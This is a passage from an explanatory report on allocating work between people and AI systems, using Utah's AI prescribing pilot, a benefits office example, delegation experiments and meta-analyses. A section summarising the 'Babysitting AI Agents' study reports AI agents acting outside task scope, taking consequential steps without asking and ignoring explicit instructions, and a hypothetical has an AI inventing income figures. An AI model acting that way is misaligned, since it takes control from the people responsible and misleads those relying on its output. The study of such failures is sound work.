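To move to the next stage, the app must reach the 100th patient, agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that should make it refer the patient to a physician. The state's AI office must then approve the move.

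The state shouldn't relax all its checks after 100 patients, because a flawed app could easily get through that many without missing a hard stop. Suppose one patient in five has a hard stop and the app misses 5% of hard stops. Among the first 100 patients, 20 would have a hard stop, and the chance that the app catches them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Among 500 patients, 100 would have one, and the chance of catching them all falls to about 0.6%.

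The last stage protects individual patients much less than the first. If physicians sample 10% of prescriptions, any particular mistake has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. But if the same fault affects 30 prescriptions in a month, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Sampling may be good enough for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be a poor way to protect people from wrongful benefit refusals.

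The 95% standard also assumes that the physicians are right, so the benefits office couldn't simply copy it. Its caseworkers are right on 90% of routine files and the AI system on 94%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only about 85% of yes-or-no decisions (0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06), and the system would fail the test even though it is more accurate than the people checking it. The office would need to compare the system's decisions with more reliable ones, such as those of a panel of experienced caseworkers.

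John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can. His objection is about ability, so the pilot could provide evidence for or against it, but the results will have little bearing on whether patients are owed a human prescriber.

Responsibility doesn't move with authority in this plan. Every prescription goes out under an overseeing physician's licence, including those in the last stage that no physician has read. Under Flemisch and colleagues' rule, this is acceptable only if the physician can control the app, for example by changing its prescribing rules or stopping it. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must insure itself or buy cover for harm the AI causes, so the cost of a mistake needn't fall on the physician alone.

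Utah had already learned from a dispute over the Doctronic pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the state signed it. The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

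The state refused, but it removed two drugs and changed the test for reducing supervision. Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance. The change makes sense because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would show very little about renewing antidepressants.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results, in which the reviewing physicians mostly agreed with Doctronic's AI. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. Nolla met with the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That oversight makes the evidence more trustworthy, because the company gains authority if the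 reviewers agree with its app.

The app can also lose authority. The company must report a severe harm, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Because the state set these triggers before the pilot began, nobody has to negotiate them while patients may be at risk.

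## Deciding who may change the split during operation

In Utah's pilot, the division of work between physicians and an app changes only at a few points that the state planned in advance. In other systems the split can change many times a day, or from one file to the next. Someone then has to decide when to change it, and that decision can matter as much as the original allocation.

A static allocation is a split that designers fix before the system runs. In the benefits office, the AI system would always decide routine claims and caseworkers would always decide unusual ones. Everyone would know who does what, but the split couldn't respond to a flood that makes thousands of payslips out of date, or to a week when half the caseworkers have flu. A dynamic allocation can change while the system runs, and there are three ways to arrange this:

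- In an adaptable system, the person changes the split. A caseworker with too many files hands ten of them to the AI system.
- In an adaptive system, the machine changes it. The AI system detects the long queue and takes ten files.
- In a negotiated system, one proposes a change and the other responds. The AI system offers to take ten files, and the caseworker gives it seven.

People who change the split themselves know that it has changed. But they have to make the decision when they have the least attention to spare, and an overloaded caseworker may not stop to work out which files to hand over. An adaptive system spares them that effort but can surprise them. For example, a caseworker might phone an applicant about a missing payslip after the system has already decided the claim. Negotiation avoids the surprise but adds another interruption, which a pilot with seconds to act has no time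 for. If a caseworker accepts every offer without reading it, a negotiated system becomes, in effect, an adaptive one.

### What sets off a change

An adaptive system needs a trigger, and each of the usual ones can misfire.

| Trigger | Example in the benefits office | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The AI system takes files when a caseworker's queue passes 80 | Ten burnt registries can be more work than 80 routine claims |
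| Events | A court ruling sends all seasonal workers' claims to caseworkers | The designer has to foresee the event, and nobody listed a flood |
| Performance | The AI system takes files from a caseworker who becomes slow or inaccurate | The caseworker may be slow because they are being careful, and errors may surface only on appeal |
| A model of the operator | Software infers from typing, eye movements or heart rate that a caseworker is overloaded | The caseworker may just have climbed the stairs |

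A workload trigger can also move the same files back and forth. Suppose the system takes ten files when a queue rises above 80 and returns them when the queue falls below 80. When the queue reaches 81, the system takes ten, which leaves 71, so it returns them and the queue is back at 81. Engineers prevent this in thermostats by using different temperatures for switching on and off. The office could have the system take files when the queue rises above 80 and return them only when it falls below 50.

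Performance triggers can have the side effect of changing how people work. For example, a caseworker who knows the system will take files from slow workers has a reason to cut phone calls short.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a longer list of triggers for AI agents. Some come from outside the delegated work, such as new instructions, a more urgent task, a service outage or a security alert. Others come from the agent doing the work, which may fall behind, exceed its budget, fail a check on an intermediate result or stop responding. The person or AI agent that delegated the work then looks for the cause and chooses a response. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the response has to be ready beforehand.

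They also want the delegator to consider the drawbacks of switching. Suppose an agent has checked 30 of 40 documents when it slows from one document a minute to one every two minutes. It will finish in 20 minutes, while a replacement that has to start again will need 40. Switching would be a mistake, even though the trigger correctly detected a decline.

The framework is a proposal with no experimental support. It lets whoever delegated the work reassign it, so it does not settle whether a person should have that power.

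### A rule for passing on one case

Machine-learning researchers have a more exact way to decide who should handle a particular case. They call it learning to defer, because they train the machine both to decide cases and to recognise which ones to leave to a person. Let *p*ₘ be the probability that the machine gets this case right, *p*ₕ the probability that the person does, and *c* the cost of asking the person, measured on the same scale. The machine should pass the case on if:

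*p*ₕ − *c* > *p*ₘ

In the benefits office, a caseworker's decision costs €20 and a wrong decision costs somebody €600. Asking a caseworker must therefore raise accuracy by at least 20/600, or about 3.3 percentage points, to cover its cost.

For example, an applicant has two part-time jobs. The AI system estimates that it has an 84% chance of deciding the claim correctly, and caseworkers are right on 90% of similar files. Subtracting 3.3 points for the cost of the caseworker's work leaves 86.7%, which is still more than 84%, so the system should pass the file to a caseworker. The expected costs lead to the same decision. They are €96 for the system (16% of €600) and €80 for the caseworker (10% of €600, plus €20 for the work).

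The answer depends on both estimates being good.

| True accuracy on files like this one | Expected cost if the machine decides | Expected cost if a caseworker decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 84%, caseworkers 90%, as estimated | €96 | €80 | Caseworker |
| Machine 90%, caseworkers 90% | €60 | €80 | Machine |
| Machine 84%, caseworkers 85% | €96 | €110 | Machine |

If either estimate is off by five or six points, this file goes to the wrong place. The loss here is small, but an overconfident machine can cause a much larger one. Suppose the system reports 95% confidence on an unusual file when it is right on only 70% of such files. It keeps the file at an expected cost of €180, when sending it to a caseworker with 88% accuracy would have had an expected cost of €92. No caseworker sees the file, so a mistake may go undetected until the applicant appeals.

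The machine's confidence also has to vary from case to case. If a system is right 77% of the time and reports 77% confidence on every case, its confidence matches its average accuracy but is useless for choosing which cases to hand to a person.

Estimating the caseworkers' accuracy gets harder once the rule is in use. If the AI system keeps nearly all the routine files, the office stops learning how well caseworkers would have decided them. The office could keep the estimate current by sending caseworkers a random sample of the files that the rule would have left with the AI system.

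### Who delegates better

A person could apply the same rule in the other direction, keeping the cases they expect to get right and giving the rest to the machine. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested both directions. They recruited 449 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Participants chose from ten possible answers for each photograph and earned five cents for each correct answer. Some could give a photograph to an image-recognition AI and earn the same amount if the AI was right.

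| Who did the work | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The people who could delegate photographs did not do significantly better than those who worked alone, and they would have done better if they had delegated every photograph.

The AI delegated a photograph whenever its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is the delegation rule with no penalty for asking and the same estimate of ability for everyone. Only three of the 146 pairings of a person with the AI did worse than the AI alone. If every photograph had gone to whichever party could classify it correctly, where either could, the score would have been about 90%, so this crude rule achieved roughly three quarters of the possible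 gain.

The 87% comes from combining answers after the experiment, though. The people in those pairings had classified all 100 photographs without knowing which ones the AI would have sent them. Their accuracy might change if they received only the hard ones, as with caseworkers who see mostly unusual files.

Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 people, to find out why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers gave one group no further guidance and advised a second to delegate every photograph rated below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically.

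| Group | Photographs delegated | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advised to delegate when unsure | 34% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation when unsure | 34% | 77.5% |

People were willing to use the AI, since they delegated far more once they had a reason to. But even with automatic delegation, they only matched the AI working alone. Their certainty was a reasonable guide to difficulty on easy photographs, but had almost no relation to it on hard ones, which fewer than 70% of people classified correctly. As a result, they delegated some photographs they would have got right and kept others they got wrong. Fügener and colleagues say people lacked metaknowledge, which means knowing what you know.

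Feedback didn't help people delegate better. In a later experiment, 141 people saw the correct answer, their own and the AI's after every photograph, but they delegated no better than a group that saw none of this. An AI can delegate well even when it is mediocre at the task itself. When the researchers blurred the photographs in another experiment, the AI's accuracy dropped to 54% and people were right on 48%, but letting the AI delegate to people raised accuracy to about 63%.

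These experiments used a simple task and an image classifier whose confidence closely matched its accuracy on average. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The benefits office's system could easily be overconfident too, since it fills gaps with plausible guesses. Before letting the system choose which files to keep, the office should compare its stated confidence with its actual accuracy, separately for routine and unusual files.

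*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test with a more recent model, GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into subtasks, proposed answers, and sent people the roughly 20% of subtasks on which its confidence was low. It sent them nearly half the subtasks in factual questions that required several lookups, but only 0.5% of those in questions about long stories. On one dataset, this arrangement did better than either people or the AI alone. On the story questions, people contributed almost nothing, so the improvement came from splitting up the questions. An office that sees better results after introducing delegation should check whether the files sent to staff contributed to the improvement.

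People can misjudge the machine as well as themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants who saw evidence of an AI's accuracy changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory required. Those beliefs strongly predicted how much they delegated. Suppose a new version of the office's system is right on 90% of unusual files, up from 70%. Caseworkers who adjust halfway will estimate its accuracy at 80%, below their own 88%, and will keep files that the system would now decide more accurately.

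### Control that people want and control that they get

The results so far favour letting the machine choose, but many people would dislike that. Most of the factory workers in Schmidbauer and Schlund's study preferred to assign tasks themselves rather than accept a fixed split. Shao and colleagues studied 844 tasks in 104 US occupations and found that, for nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

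*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) extended the question beyond paid work with a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine imaginary uses of an AI agent, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would delegate, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The survey covered 45 uses and produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents wanted the agent to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96 and emotional support 1.51.

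People who trusted the agent, had used AI for the same task or expected to save money wanted to delegate more. Those who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, even after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control of the important decisions. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but ask before confirming any. In the written answers, 48% asked the agent to carry out the task and 66% asked for help or collaboration, with many asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule, which is weak evidence that people want the final say. However, some may have taken that right for granted, and the researchers asked only people who wanted at least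 some help from AI.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a firmer position in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. They accept that advanced agents may adjust their working goals as conditions change, but hold that people should set the basic goals and make the critical decisions, however capable the agents become. This is a view about who ought to hold power, so better results from AI delegation wouldn't refute it.

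An agent with ability to spare has to adjust when the other is at its limit. Mandischer and colleagues observe that the agent with more to spare will usually be the machine, so it will probably end up deciding the split anyway. They cite Fügener and colleagues' results in support, but also see a conflict with the rule that authority should not exceed ability. They call the arrangement "unbalanced" and draw no firm conclusion.

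The observation is plausible as a prediction, but it is a weak argument for giving the machine authority. A robot's long reach gives it no special information about how far a person should stretch. In the image experiments, the AI delegated well because its confidence helped predict its mistakes, even when it was right only about half the time. Whoever chooses the split needs that kind of judgment, and spare strength or speed is a poor substitute for it.

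Ride-hailing and delivery companies already use software to assign work and set performance targets. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites a growing body of research that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. If the AI system in the benefits office sent caseworkers every file it had difficulty processing, the office could become more accurate, but caseworkers would be left with only the troublesome work, as they are under leftover allocation.

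### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a way for people to keep control of delegation without specifying every step. They borrowed it from sport, where a captain can direct the whole team by naming a play, because the players have practised it and know roughly what to do. In their version, a person supervising machines such as unmanned vehicles calls a play, and the machines work out the details. The person can also add restrictions or dictate particular steps, and so chooses how much to delegate each time.

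In the benefits office, a caseworker could call a "seasonal worker" play. The AI system would collect a year of bank statements, lay out the income month by month, calculate it over each period the law might allow, and stop before making a decision. For an applicant who spent March in hospital, the caseworker could call the same play with an instruction to show March separately. After a flood, the manager could call a play in which the system stops all decisions in the affected towns and asks employers for new payslips.

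Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. The more a person leaves to the machine, the less work they have, but the less sure they can be of what it will do. A familiar play eases this trade-off because the person knows roughly what to expect. AI agents can now follow instructions that nobody has prepared in advance, so the office doesn't need a play for every situation. But when it has a play, it can test it before anyone uses it on a real claim.

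Plays still depend on someone calling the right one at the right time, and a caseworker who doesn't realise a file is difficult won't call anything. The person may also lose touch with the work after calling a play. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists disengagement from the output as the drawback of a similar pattern, in which the person starts the task, checks some of the results, and takes back authority if they are disappointing. It recommends this pattern for self-contained tasks. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that longer runs leave people fewer chances to intervene, so more depends on the original instructions. A play that runs for an hour should therefore include at least one planned stop.

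### Allocating by trust

Plays leave the choice with a person. In *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Chris Baber and colleagues would have all the members of a team, human and machine, contribute to it through their trust in one another. They divide trust into three parts:

- capability, or whether the agent can perform the function now, which includes being free and in the right place
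- predictability, or how likely it is to succeed
- integrity, or whether it keeps to the team's goals and its moral and legal limits

Team members update their trust as the work proceeds. If the most suitable agent for a function has lost its teammates' trust, the function can go to the next most suitable agent, provided that agent will also stay within the limits. The agents can negotiate the change, and Baber and colleagues suggest treating the result as a contract between the agent that performs the function and those its performance affects.

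They explored the idea with four simulated agents escaping from a maze. A red square is a token for the agent that collects tokens and a trap for the others, so an agent that reports "red square" has to explain what the square means. The team's goal is to escape quickly, but an agent can also pursue its own goal, such as collecting more tokens. The agents' trust scores rose and fell as they made their choices. The simulation shows that the trust scores can be calculated, but it involved no people, whose trust may be slower to change and harder to express as a number.

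Combining the three parts into one score is also risky. Suppose the office rates each part from 0 to 3. The AI system scores 3 for capability, 3 for predictability and 0 for integrity because it has been inventing missing income figures. A caseworker scores 2 on each. Both total 6, but only the caseworker should establish anyone's income. Integrity works better as a minimum that an agent must meet before anyone considers its other scores. This is close to what Baber and colleagues intend when they require the replacement to stay within moral and legal limits.

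The contract is useful for the office because it includes people who neither give nor receive the work. If the AI system and one caseworker agree that the system will start establishing income for the self-employed, the caseworker who later signs the refusals should have a say too.

### Agents that don't ask

All these arrangements assume that an agent will stay within its share of the work and ask when it should. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) examined how often users report that agents don't. The researchers analyzed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or running AI models. With a language model's help, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user hadn't wanted. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 types.

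Several types amount to an agent changing the split without permission.

| Failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Departs from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Acts outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asks when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked needlessly. But people post about what annoys or alarms them, and Mittal and colleagues found that how often a failure was mentioned on Reddit was unrelated to how many people in their survey had experienced it. The posts are therefore better evidence of which failures can happen than of how common they are.

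In the survey, 73 experienced users of AI agents each rated five of 23 types of failure. The types they rated as more severe tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (severity and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). Consequential steps taken without asking were among the severe and hard-to-notice failures, while needless questions ranked among the least severe. This is a good reason to make an agent ask when it is unsure whether it may act. However, although one needless question is a small nuisance, a caseworker who got 80 a day would learn to click "yes" without reading.

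Users most often said they would respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, they tended to propose changing its permissions. Changing permissions seems the better remedy, since in 13% of the reported failures the agent did not follow explicit instructions.

### Who should decide in the benefits office

The office could divide the power to change the split among the AI system, the caseworkers and the manager. The AI system could use the delegation rule to pass any file to a caseworker, because its confidence can identify difficult files that a busy person would miss, but it shouldn't be able to take a file from a caseworker. Caseworkers could take any file from the system at any time, and could give it any type of work that the office has tested it on. Only the manager could add to these types of work or change the cost of asking.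 The software's permissions would enforce these limits.

Under this arrangement, the system can still overload the caseworkers by passing on too many files. If the rule selects 300 files on a day when they have time for 250, the office should send them the 250 on which they are likely to improve most over the machine. This has the same effect as raising the cost of asking. If that cost rises from 3.3 to 6 percentage points, each extra file left with the machine loses the office at most €16 on average, while an unusual file with an 18-point difference still goes to a caseworker.

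The manager can't use this adjustment for refusals, because the statute requires a person to decide them however long the queue is. Those files have to wait until a caseworker is free, even if the AI system is idle.

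## Testing the allocation and revising it

The benefits office has now divided the work between caseworkers and the AI system, and has rules for changing that division from file to file. Both depend on accuracy figures the manager collected before the work was divided. The manager still has to check whether the arrangement works, and keep checking, because the software, the law and the caseworkers' skills will change.

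### What to measure

Measuring should start while the old arrangement is still running. An office that never recorded how long applicants waited, or how many appeals succeeded, will have nothing to compare the new figures with.

*Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* lists eight issues for designers to measure. The examples in the table apply them to the benefits office.

| Issue | What the office could measure |
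|---|---|
| Workload | Each caseworker's work, hour by hour |
| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | Functions that the system performs but a caseworker answers for, and the time spent monitoring them |
| Incoherent allocation | The share of functions that one agent handles entirely |
| Interruptions | How often the system's questions arrive during a phone call |
| Unstable work | The share of a caseworker's actions that the caseworker couldn't foresee |
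| Limits of the automation | Hours in which the system decides files unlike those the office tested it on |
| Room for people to adapt | Whether the split still works when caseworkers have time only for the most urgent steps |
| Performance | Correct decisions, days to a decision, successful appeals |

Improving one measure can worsen another, so the manager has to look at them together. For example, if the system asked caseworkers fewer questions, it would interrupt them less but guess more often.

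Waiting should be measured separately from work, because a file can require very little work and still take days. In a queue of steady length, the average wait is the number of files waiting divided by the number finished per day. If caseworkers finish 200 unusual files a day and 600 are waiting, a new applicant waits three days for 12 minutes of work. Caseworkers can also be left waiting if the system collects documents slowly and releases most of the day's files at three in the afternoon. An hourly record would show this idle time, which a daily total would hide.

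The office also learns little from routine figures about what happens when the automation fails, which is when more automation seems to do the most harm. It can test this by planting files with known errors among those that caseworkers check, and blocking the letters for the planted files. If it plants 40 in a month and caseworkers catch 24, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that caseworkers miss many errors, but not to detect a small improvement the following month. The office should also occasionally switch the system off for a morning to see whether caseworkers can handle the urgent cases without it.

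### Four splits on a flight deck

Eric Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, applied the same eight measures to an airliner descending into Los Angeles. The simulated flight began at 31,000 feet and took about 28 minutes. The researchers compared four splits:

- **Highly automated:** air traffic control's instructions go straight into the flight computer, which manages the route and the descent while the pilot monitors it.
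- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer.
- **Mixed:** the computer follows the route, and the pilot sets the altitude and speed.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets the heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot holds them.

They tested each split in a normal descent and in three versions each of three disruptions: a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route, and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how far ahead the simulated pilot planned (three settings) and how many actions the pilot could handle at once (three, seven or practically unlimited). With four splits and ten scenarios, this made 360 flights.

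| Split | Pilot's actions per flight, with unlimited capacity | Interruptions per flight | Functions with a mismatch | Functions held entirely by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 0.18 | 3 | 67% |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 0.22 | 2 | 71% |
| Mixed | 902 | 0.99 | 1 | 67% |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 1.03 | 0 | 76% |

A designer could have worked out the last two columns on paper from a list of functions and the agents that hold them. The mostly manual split looks best on those columns, and the mixed split looks no worse than the highly automated one. But in the simulation, the mixed split gave the pilot about two-thirds more actions than the highly automated split, because the pilot had to set the altitude and speed by hand and also watch the computer follow the route. These actions would have taken about 40 minutes if done one after another, so the pilot had to do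 some of them at the same time during the 28-minute flight.

Automation also saved less work than one would expect from the number of actions. In the two most automated splits, monitoring replaced much of the hands-on work, and the pilot's actions did not take significantly less total time than in the mostly manual split. When the simulated pilot reached the limit of what they could handle, they usually dropped monitoring first, including monitoring of functions that the computer performed but the pilot was responsible for.

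The best split depended on what went wrong. After a late instruction to descend, the two most automated splits led to more broken air traffic restrictions, because the computer kept to a preset maximum rate of descent. In the other two, the pilot could command a steeper descent. The tailwind reversed the result, because the computer corrected for the wind constantly while the pilot did so only at intervals. Across all the scenarios, the number of broken restrictions showed no pattern, so someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the split hardly mattered.

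A designer might also have been surprised that the automation interrupted the pilot's checklists and briefings about five times as often in the two more manual splits. This apparently happened because the aircraft's speed drifted more and set off more alerts. According to *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), such effects are especially likely to be missed on paper when the agents have to work closely together.

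No real pilots took part, though, and some of the results follow directly from the researchers' assumptions. They gave monitoring a low priority, so the simulated pilot was bound to drop it under pressure. They also assumed that the pilot wouldn't notice the preset limit on the rate of descent, though a real crew might. The simulation is therefore better at showing where a division of work could fail than at predicting how often it will.

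The benefits office could do something similar by running last year's files through several possible splits, including those from a week with a flood and a week when half the caseworkers had flu. It should report the results for those weeks separately, since a yearly average would hide them.

### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

Caseworkers who use the AI system may do better than caseworkers alone but worse than the system alone. The first comparison usually favors caseworkers who use the system, so an office that makes only that comparison will probably call its project a success.

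Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

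If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

Combinations of people and machines did much better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Type of result | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
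| Tasks that involve choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 results were for creative tasks. The overall result for these tasks was significantly better than for decisions, but the true effect could be zero.

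One set of experiments shows why it matters whether the person or the machine is better alone. When sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That would also fit the office's figures, where caseworkers have more to contribute on unusual files than on routine ones.

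However, these experiments hardly tested division of labour. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so both usually worked through the whole problem. That resembles a caseworker approving the AI system's recommendations, so the results are a good reason to be sceptical of that arrangement for routine files. They are much weaker evidence about having the caseworker and the AI system decide different files. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average *g* was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work could have helped a lot or done considerable harm.

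The analysis also leaves out work that either the person or the machine can't do alone, because every experiment had to measure how each performed alone. An interview in a language that no caseworker speaks would not have qualified.

### Newer evidence on combinations

The poor average may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

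With feedback, the average *g* against the better of the two was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the contrast was stronger, with +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether to believe them. But none of the studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. In Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiments, feedback did not improve people's delegation.

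The newest analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on far more research. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. A different AI model checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no errors.

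Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). This suggests that better AI hasn't solved the problem by itself. It doesn't show that combinations have become worse, because the second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments and its confidence interval overlaps with the 2024 one. That figure also comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

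The new analysis, unlike the earlier one, found that combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than the rest. This is encouraging for the office's plan, but the researchers call the finding exploratory. They compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The office should therefore measure how caseworkers alone, the AI system alone and the split between them perform on the same kinds of file. The system cannot legally decide refusals alone, so for those the useful comparison is between the split and unaided caseworkers.

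### How an allocation changes people's abilities

Most of the experiments behind these averages ended before anyone's skills could have changed much, but in an office the division of work determines what caseworkers practise for years.

The 1951 Fitts report's warning about pilots' manual skill anticipated a broader argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to deal with the failures, but people keep the skill to handle failures by doing the work that the designers automated. The problem can stay hidden for years because the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, which their successors never got to do.

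A study of endoscopists offers some evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

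People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among those with the assistant, the ones who engaged more with the problem tended to learn more. The programmers hadn't lost a skill they already had, so the remedy is probably different from the one for endoscopists. An office whose new staff aren't learning a skill should change how it trains them, whereas an office whose experienced staff are losing one should give them more practice.

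*The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) brings together other results that show how much depends on the design. In one field experiment, school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse once it was gone. A version with safeguards, designed with teachers' help, largely prevented the loss. In another study, a carefully designed AI tutor substantially improved undergraduates' learning in physics. Across four experiments with 3,562 participants, AI improved people's professional work while they used it, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to work they later did without it. This doesn't show that anyone's skill declined.

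At the benefits office, the split could invalidate the figures that justified it. Suppose the system starts drafting decisions on unusual files as well, and after two years the caseworkers' accuracy without it has fallen from 88% to 80%. Neither the caseworkers nor the system would then reach the office's 85% minimum. If a new version of the system scored 82%, a comparison would favour the machine, partly because the earlier arrangement had made the caseworkers less accurate.

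To prevent this, the office could give caseworkers 50 routine files a day for practice. That would cost about €975 a day in extra processing and €1,200 for two extra wrong decisions at €600 each. The total of €2,175 equals the cost of about 3.6 wrong decisions. Caseworkers decide 200 unusual files a day, so the practice pays for itself if it prevents a drop of 1.8 percentage points in their accuracy on those files. The office would have to test whether routine files give them the right kind of practice.

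### Counting retained ability as a result

In October 2026, Trifonov and Levit proposed "developmental function allocation", in which designers would evaluate a division of work by what people can still do without help, as well as by how well people and machines perform together. They would ask which ability the work is supposed to develop, who supplies the reasoning that matters, and what the person can do when similar help is unavailable.

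Under the proposal, people can still hand over tasks such as transcription or routine calculation, and they may lose nothing that matters by doing so. Handing over the diagnosis of a software failure is riskier, because an engineer who only installs the AI's repair may be unable to deal with the next failure. An expert may lose little from this help, but a beginner loses the practice needed to become an expert.

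To protect such practice, Trifonov and Levit want the AI to hold back the important step until the person has tried it. In the gardener's case, the caseworker would choose the period for counting income before seeing the system's choice. This takes a few seconds, and managers could use the recorded choices to see how well caseworkers judge these cases unaided.

They also suggest that an organisation's expertise behaves like a stock that grows with practice and shrinks when skills go unused or people leave. If so, each team's decision to automate could be sensible, yet the organisation could still gradually run out of people able to train newcomers or take over after a failure.

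All of this is still untested. Trifonov and Levit's article is a position paper with no data, written mainly about education, but it describes the experiments that would be needed. In one, researchers would randomly assign learners either to attempt a key step before seeing it or to see it first and then explain it. After a delay, both groups would work on a similar problem without help. Trifonov and Levit predict that attempting the step first will help, but less or not at all for learners who have already mastered the step or lack the necessary background. An experiment precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit would count against their prediction.

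The office can start measuring without waiting for those experiments. If each of its ten caseworkers decides 20 old, unusual files without the system every quarter, the office gets 200 decisions a quarter. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough for the office to detect a fall to 80%.

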